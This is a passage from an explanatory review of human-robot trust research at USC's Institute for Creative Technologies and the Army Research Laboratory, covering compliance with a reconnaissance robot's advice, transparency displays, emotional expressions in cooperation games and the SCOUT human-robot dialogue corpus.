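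| | Online, three missions | Military college | Online, 45 buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in compliance per questionnaire point | +0.7 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) | −5.2 |
| Change if the person followed the first recommendation | +8.6 | +4.3 | +11.5 |
| Variation explained by conditions alone | 42.0% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| With the questionnaire added | 42.2% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| With the first choice added | 45.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |

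The questionnaire did not predict compliance in the first two experiments. In the third, people with a higher disposition to trust unexpectedly complied less. Each extra point went with about 5 percentage points less compliance, or roughly two more buildings where the person ignored the robot. The questionnaire also did not predict the first choice in any experiment, although its creators had expected disposition to trust to matter most at the start of a relationship.

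One probable reason is that McKnight and colleagues designed the questionnaire in 2002 for online shopping. They checked it against what people said they would do on a website, not against what they bought or disclosed. Its questions are also about people in general, and someone can believe most people are honest without believing a robot's camera works. The result therefore doesn't count against the ratings people gave the robot itself after each mission, which Wang and colleagues had found to be related to the next choice.

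In all three experiments, people's first choice to follow or reject the robot's recommendation predicted their later compliance. In the 45-building mission, people who followed the first recommendation complied nearly 12 percentage points more afterwards, but this choice and the experimental conditions together explained only about 13% of the variation in compliance. The choice people made right after the robot's first mistake, which came at the sixth building, was a better predictor. Those who followed the robot then complied nearly 19 points more in the rest of the mission.

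The military-college results are the weakest. The analysis included only 49 people, and the prediction as a whole was not statistically significant even with the first choice added. Compliance over the entire first mission did not predict later compliance. The students may still have been experimenting, since 72 of them produced 55 different sequences of choices in that mission and nobody followed every recommendation. Each later mission also brought a different robot.

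Earlier choices can be expected to predict later choices of the same kind. Gurney and colleagues suggested that early compliance may reflect a person's real predisposition to trust better than the questionnaire does, but they acknowledged that past behaviour can also capture other influences. Those influences matter for a robot that adapts. If a person skips the gear out of impatience, a forecast based on earlier choices may be accurate, but a fuller account of the sensor readings is unlikely to change the person's behaviour.

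### Rating the robot by one's own results

People's own success may also affect the ratings they give after a mission. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney and colleagues examined this effect on ratings of the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity. The robot's readings and recommendations followed a fixed script, so people with the same robot and explanation differed only in how they responded to its advice. The analysis controlled for the experimental conditions and compliance.

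People who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent. Each additional correct decision was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale in the three-mission experiment, and about 0.10 points higher in the 45-building experiment.

The results for ability and integrity were less consistent. Ability ratings rose with correct decisions in the 45-building experiment, but adding people's choices to the analysis did not significantly improve its predictions. In the three-mission experiment, only 78 people had completed the ability questions, too few to detect much. Integrity ratings rose with correct decisions in the three-mission experiment but not in the 45-building one. The researchers had cut the integrity scale to three questions because the others did not suit a robot.

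Gurney and colleagues interpreted the benevolence result as a bias like the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain events by someone's character and overlook the circumstances. A person who has done badly may feel bad and let that affect the rating, or may find it more comfortable to blame the robot.

Their figures allow a less irrational explanation. In the 45-building experiment, the benevolence rating also fell by 5.2 points as compliance went from 0 to 100%, with correct decisions held constant. Following bad advice once means one more recommendation followed and one fewer correct decision, and together these lower the rating by about 0.22 points. Following good advice once adds one to both counts, and the effects nearly cancel out. On these estimates, people rated the robot lower for bad advice they had taken, and good advice they had refused made almost no difference.

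That looks more like blame for a specific harm than a general effect of doing badly. Gurney and colleagues accepted that harm from bad advice is relevant to a rating, and only the people who followed the advice suffered it. For the three-mission experiment, the same calculation gives a drop of 0.17 points for following bad advice and a rise of 0.08 for following good advice. This fits a general effect of success better, but the compliance figure used in the calculation was not significant.

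The researchers had not collected the ratings to test this idea, and other differences between people could explain the link. For example, attentive participants might both make better decisions and give higher ratings. Gurney and colleagues proposed an experiment that would change people's mood while holding performance equal, to see whether the ratings changed.

The 2017 and 2023 analyses also interpret overlapping data in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues took the link between good decisions and high ratings as a sign that people trust a robot they understand, whereas Gurney and colleagues took a similar link as a sign that people credit the robot with their own success. Either way, an explanation that improves decisions may raise ratings because the mission went better. The high ratings that people gave the faulty robot when it explained itself are therefore weak evidence of what they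 thought of the explanation.

### Other tasks and whole teams

Gurney, Miller and Pynadath gave people complex choices to make with an AI helper in a 2023 project, according to an abstract in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Publications* list. They found that the way they framed the task affected how people worked with the helper. Some participants, particularly those who saw the task in terms of losses, trusted the helper too much and got worse results. The robot experiments did not vary how the task was framed.

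Pynadath and colleagues built an agent to advise a human team during a search-and-rescue task in the video game Minecraft. The agent estimates how well the team is working together, rather than one person's trust, and uses partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) both to make that estimate and to choose how to help. It receives only measures of teamwork that could apply to any task, which software from other research groups computes from what happens in the game, and doesn't observe the game or the players directly. This should make the agent easier to move to a new setting, but it has no independent way to detect when those measures are wrong.

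## Studies of transparency panels, emotional expressions and dialogue

ICT's reconnaissance robot gave its reasons just before a person had to act. ARL has also studied display panels that people can consult throughout a mission. Other researchers at the two organisations examined how people respond to a computer player's facial expressions and how they talk to a remote robot.

### Three levels of information

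ICT's studies use "transparency" to mean a person's understanding of the machine's decisions, while ARL uses it to mean a display's capacity to provide that understanding. ARL's model builds on Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, comprehend it and project what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) sets out the information a machine should supply at each of these three levels. *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021) phrases the levels as questions.

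The table applies them to the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries an infantry squad's supplies. The last column roughly matches the messages of ICT's robot.

| Level | Question | Squad Member's panel | Reconnaissance robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is going on, and what is the agent trying to achieve? | Location, remaining resources, current goal, what the soldiers seem to be doing | The verdict that a building is safe or dangerous |
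| 2 | Why is the agent doing it? | The main motive for the plan, such as saving time | What each sensor detected |
| 3 | What should the operator expect to happen? | Predicted arrival time and use of resources, sometimes with their uncertainty | The chance of injury, and the confidence figure |

On this reading, a confidence explanation provides levels 1 and 3 but not level 2. That may be why the military-college students who saw percentages felt they understood the robot better but were worse at naming its faulty part.

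Machine learning complicates all three levels. When a robot updates its model, its earlier reasons may no longer hold, and a person who had learned to predict the robot has to start again. In 2018, ICT and ARL researchers considered what the three-level model would require of POMDP agents that use reinforcement learning, and how software could generate their explanations. How a system that keeps learning should convey its new capabilities was still on Chen's list of open problems in 2021. ICT tried to address this with a later robot that reported each change to its model.

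### Robot errors and displayed reasoning

Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, tested four versions of the panel, which showed level 1, levels 1 and 2, all three levels, or all three plus marks for uncertainty. Each participant used every version while watching a virtual environment for threats.

The researchers asked factual questions about the robot, a stronger test of understanding than ICT's ratings. People were better at answering questions about the robot's reasons and predicting what it would do with all three levels than with two. The gains were modest, with the choice of panel accounting for roughly 6% of the variation in scores. People also reported the most trust with all three levels. The uncertainty marks brought no further benefit, and none of the versions changed how hard people felt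 they were working.

Most research of this kind had used machines that never made mistakes. In the Army Research Laboratory's (ARL) third and last Squad Member study, the robot made mistakes. ARL ran the study with the University of Central Florida, not ICT, and described it in *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019). Participants watched a simulated squad and its robot cross a training course. The soldiers always reacted correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood a situation and did the wrong thing.

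The journal article *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) describes a two-by-two experiment. The robot was reliable or unreliable, and its panel showed less or more of the robot's reasoning. Each participant saw all four combinations and also had to spot targets in the surroundings.

People who had seen the robot make an error trusted it less and expected it to be less reliable, even if it made no further mistakes. Those ratings recovered slowly, while people's confidence in their own judgement of the robot stayed low for the rest of the trials. Showing more of the robot's reasoning raised trust only when it was collecting or filtering information. Neither the errors nor the amount of reasoning shown affected target detection, workload or situation awareness.

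The ARL study and ICT's first experiment made different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. ICT compared explanations with a recommendation alone, and found that people who received a useful explanation rated a faulty robot almost as highly as a perfect one. ARL's simpler panel already showed the robot's actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome, so its study tested only whether the underlying logic would add anything.

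The participants' roles differed too. In ICT's mission, an explanation could keep a participant from making a fatal mistake. ARL's participants observed the robot, and understanding its logic did not help them with their own task of finding targets. If people rate a robot partly by their own results, as Gurney and colleagues suggested, ARL's panel had little chance of improving the robot's ratings.

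Participants didn't have to decide whether to rely on the Squad Member, so the study doesn't show whether its errors or its reasoning matter more for trust calibration. Well-calibrated trust should fall to some extent when a robot makes mistakes.

### When people must accept or reject a plan

Other ARL work did ask people to make that decision. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, published in 2016, in which an AI planner proposed ways to use a group of unmanned vehicles and college students accepted or rejected its plans. When the students saw all three levels of information, they accepted more of the good plans and rejected more of the bad ones than when they saw less. They also trusted the planner more and took no longer to decide. In a replication by Stowers and colleagues, the fullest display again improved decisions, but people took longer to make them.

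These results agree with ICT's, since in both cases the information helped people tell good advice from bad. Experiments with another assistant, RoboLeader, show that this benefit can easily disappear. RoboLeader recommended route changes to a person guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. It gave the recommendation alone, with a reason such as dense fog ahead, or with both the reason and the age of the information.

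When people knew little about the alternative route, seeing the reason for the recommendation made them less complacent and improved their choices. When the age of the information was also shown, performance fell back to about the level of the recommendation alone. Chen and colleagues thought that people found the age hard to interpret. Participants reported *more* trust in the two conditions where they performed worse, so choosing a design by trust ratings would have meant rejecting the best version.

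In a second experiment, people had information about both routes, so they needed RoboLeader's reasons less. Seeing the reasons brought no clear benefit and seemed to hurt the performance of people whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to complacency.

Chen summarized this research in 2021 as showing that more transparency improves performance without increasing workload. The RoboLeader results are an exception for performance, and an earlier study by Helldin and colleagues is an exception for workload. In that study, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets, but it slowed them down and increased their workload. Chen also cited a 2021 finding by Bhaskara and colleagues that level 3 predictions may lead people to trust an unreliable agent too much. ICT later saw something similar when its census AI gave high confidence figures for wrong answers.

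### Emotional expressions in a cooperation game

Panels and explanations mostly help people judge whether a machine is competent, while facial expressions may help them infer its goals. De Melo, Gratch and Carnevale studied these inferences in *Reverse Appraisal*, using three experiments in which people played the iterated prisoner's dilemma against computer players that displayed emotions. De Melo and Gratch were at ICT at the time, and Carnevale was at USC's business school.

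In each round of this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets none. A player then scores more in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does. But over many rounds, two players who keep cooperating score much higher than two who keep defecting, so each has good reason to consider what the other intends.

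The researchers found that people trusted a computer player more, and cooperated with it more, when it smiled after both sides had cooperated than when it showed the same smile after exploiting them.

They called their explanation reverse appraisal. In appraisal theories of emotion, people react to an event according to how it affects their goals, so an observer can infer those goals from the reaction. If the other player smiles after mutual cooperation, that suggests it likes the outcome and will probably cooperate again. If it smiles after exploiting the observer, that suggests it is competitive. On this account, expressions change people's behaviour by changing what they expect the other player to do, and not just by improving their mood.

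The effect tended to be stronger when people believed that another person controlled the face. In *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion*, a later Army-sponsored study by Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues, participants played 20 rounds for money against a computer agent but were told it was another participant. Their reactions may therefore be a poor guide to how they would treat an agent they knew was a computer. By the time of this study, de Melo had moved to ARL, while Gratch was still at USC.

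Generalizing from these games to a robot teammate is harder because the risks differ. A player in a prisoner's dilemma can be exploited by an opponent with separate interests, whereas the reconnaissance robot has no competing interests but can be wrong. In ICT's decision model, an expression gives information about the rewards, while a broken camera causes errors in the observations. A robot that gave full weight to a person's safety and showed suitable concern could therefore still send that person unprotected into a building with gunmen inside. A sympathetic face might even make the bad advice more persuasive.

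Emotional expressions could be useful when people don't know a machine's priorities. If a robot valued speed far above safety, looking satisfied after a quick mission in which a teammate was injured would alert people to that priority. But the expression has to reflect the robot's actual rewards, and a designer can just as easily program a concerned face for a robot that gives injuries almost no weight. If two computer players follow the same strategy and differ only in their expressions, a person who cooperates more with one of them has been influenced by the expressions, but their trust is no better calibrated.

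### Talking to a remote robot

In a third line of work, the person gives instructions and the robot must work out whether it can follow them. ARL and ICT collected these conversations in the Situated Corpus of Understanding Transactions, or SCOUT (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024). Most of the team worked at ARL, while David Traum, Ron Artstein and Anton Leuski were at ICT.

Each participant, known as the commander, sent a small wheeled robot through an unfamiliar house to count doorways, shovels and shoes. The commander spoke freely into a microphone and received text replies. The commander could see a map that grew as the robot's laser scanner covered more of the house, and could request still photos, but had no live video.

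*Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (Bonial, Lukin and colleagues, 2024) describes a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which two hidden operators controlled a robot that commanders believed was autonomous. One operator interpreted the commanders' instructions and wrote the replies, and the other steered the robot with a joystick. This let the team record how people talk to a capable robot before anyone had built one, and then use the recordings to automate the first operator's job.

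| Experiment | What produced the replies | Robot and house | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An operator typing | Physical | 30 |
| 2 | An operator choosing from prepared messages | Physical | 30 |
| 3 | An operator choosing from prepared messages | Simulated | 188 |
| 4 | Software | Simulated | 30 |

The corpus contains 89,056 utterances and 5,785 photos from 278 dialogues with 93 commanders. The commanders produced 25,386 utterances, and the rest are replies to them and messages between the two sides of the hidden operation. A person steered the robot in all four experiments, so none tested a fully autonomous robot.

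The team trained the software on the first two experiments and tested it on part of the third. It chose the correct response 61% to 75% of the time, depending on the training method. More than half of its wrong responses would still have been appropriate or nearly so, such as a turn of a slightly different size. If that held for every training method, at least four in five of all its responses would have been appropriate or close to it.

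With real commanders, the software seems to have caused more trouble. Lukin and colleagues compared experiment 4 with 30 random dialogues from experiment 3. The commanders' vocabulary fell from 675 different words to 320, and their average utterance from 4.5 words to 3.3, while the messages sent to them more than doubled in total length. The researchers suspected that misunderstandings had made people simplify their speech. Speech recognition got about a quarter of the words wrong, once turning "45 degrees" into "for you to grieve". These figures reflect the technology of the time, but they are also evidence, from behavior rather than questionnaires, of people adjusting to a machine's limits.

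### How the robot reports what it cannot do

The robot could drive and turn but had no arms, and commanders had to learn what it could do by trying things. It told them when a request was impossible and reported problems with what it could see. In one exchange that Bonial and colleagues reproduce, a commander told the robot to continue down a hallway beneath an overhead light. The robot, which had moved since its last photo, replied that it could not see such a light from its current position and offered to send a new picture. The commander accepted, then gave a new instruction using a red bucket as the landmark.

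This reply admitted failure, identified the part of the instruction that had caused the problem, and offered a way to fix it. In another dialogue, the robot reported seeing more than one doorway and asked whether the commander meant the one on its left. The robot gave both replies before acting, whereas ICT's reconnaissance robot admitted its errors only after the person had been inside the building.

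The team annotated some of the dialogues with a formal representation of meaning so that software could produce such replies. The representation records what a speaker is trying to do, such as give a command or make a promise, and links different wordings to one robot action, so that "turn", "rotate" and "pivot" all become the same rotation. It also distinguishes "I will move" from "I am moving" and "I moved", and marks whether an instruction has an end point the robot can reach. These distinctions let the robot report whether it has understood an instruction, is carrying it out or has finished, which is much of the information required at level 1 of ARL's model.

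The project did measure trust. *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences* (Lukin, Pollard and colleagues, 2018) found that trust correlated with how people phrased their instructions. As trust and experience grew, commanders gave longer instructions and combined several actions in one. Another analysis of the project's data found that they also began to use more landmarks ("move to the door in front of you") and fewer distances ("move forward five feet").

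These changes could indicate greater reliance, since naming a landmark leaves the robot to find the door, and combining instructions leaves it unsupervised for longer. But the changes were only correlated with trust, and practice alone could have changed how people spoke. The robot gave no recommendations, so the project could not study compliance. It also didn't establish whether people delegated more when the robot was actually more reliable.

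More recent work with the corpus has focused on its language. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) compared SCOUT with other collections of instructions for robots and found that SCOUT's conversations were the most spontaneous.
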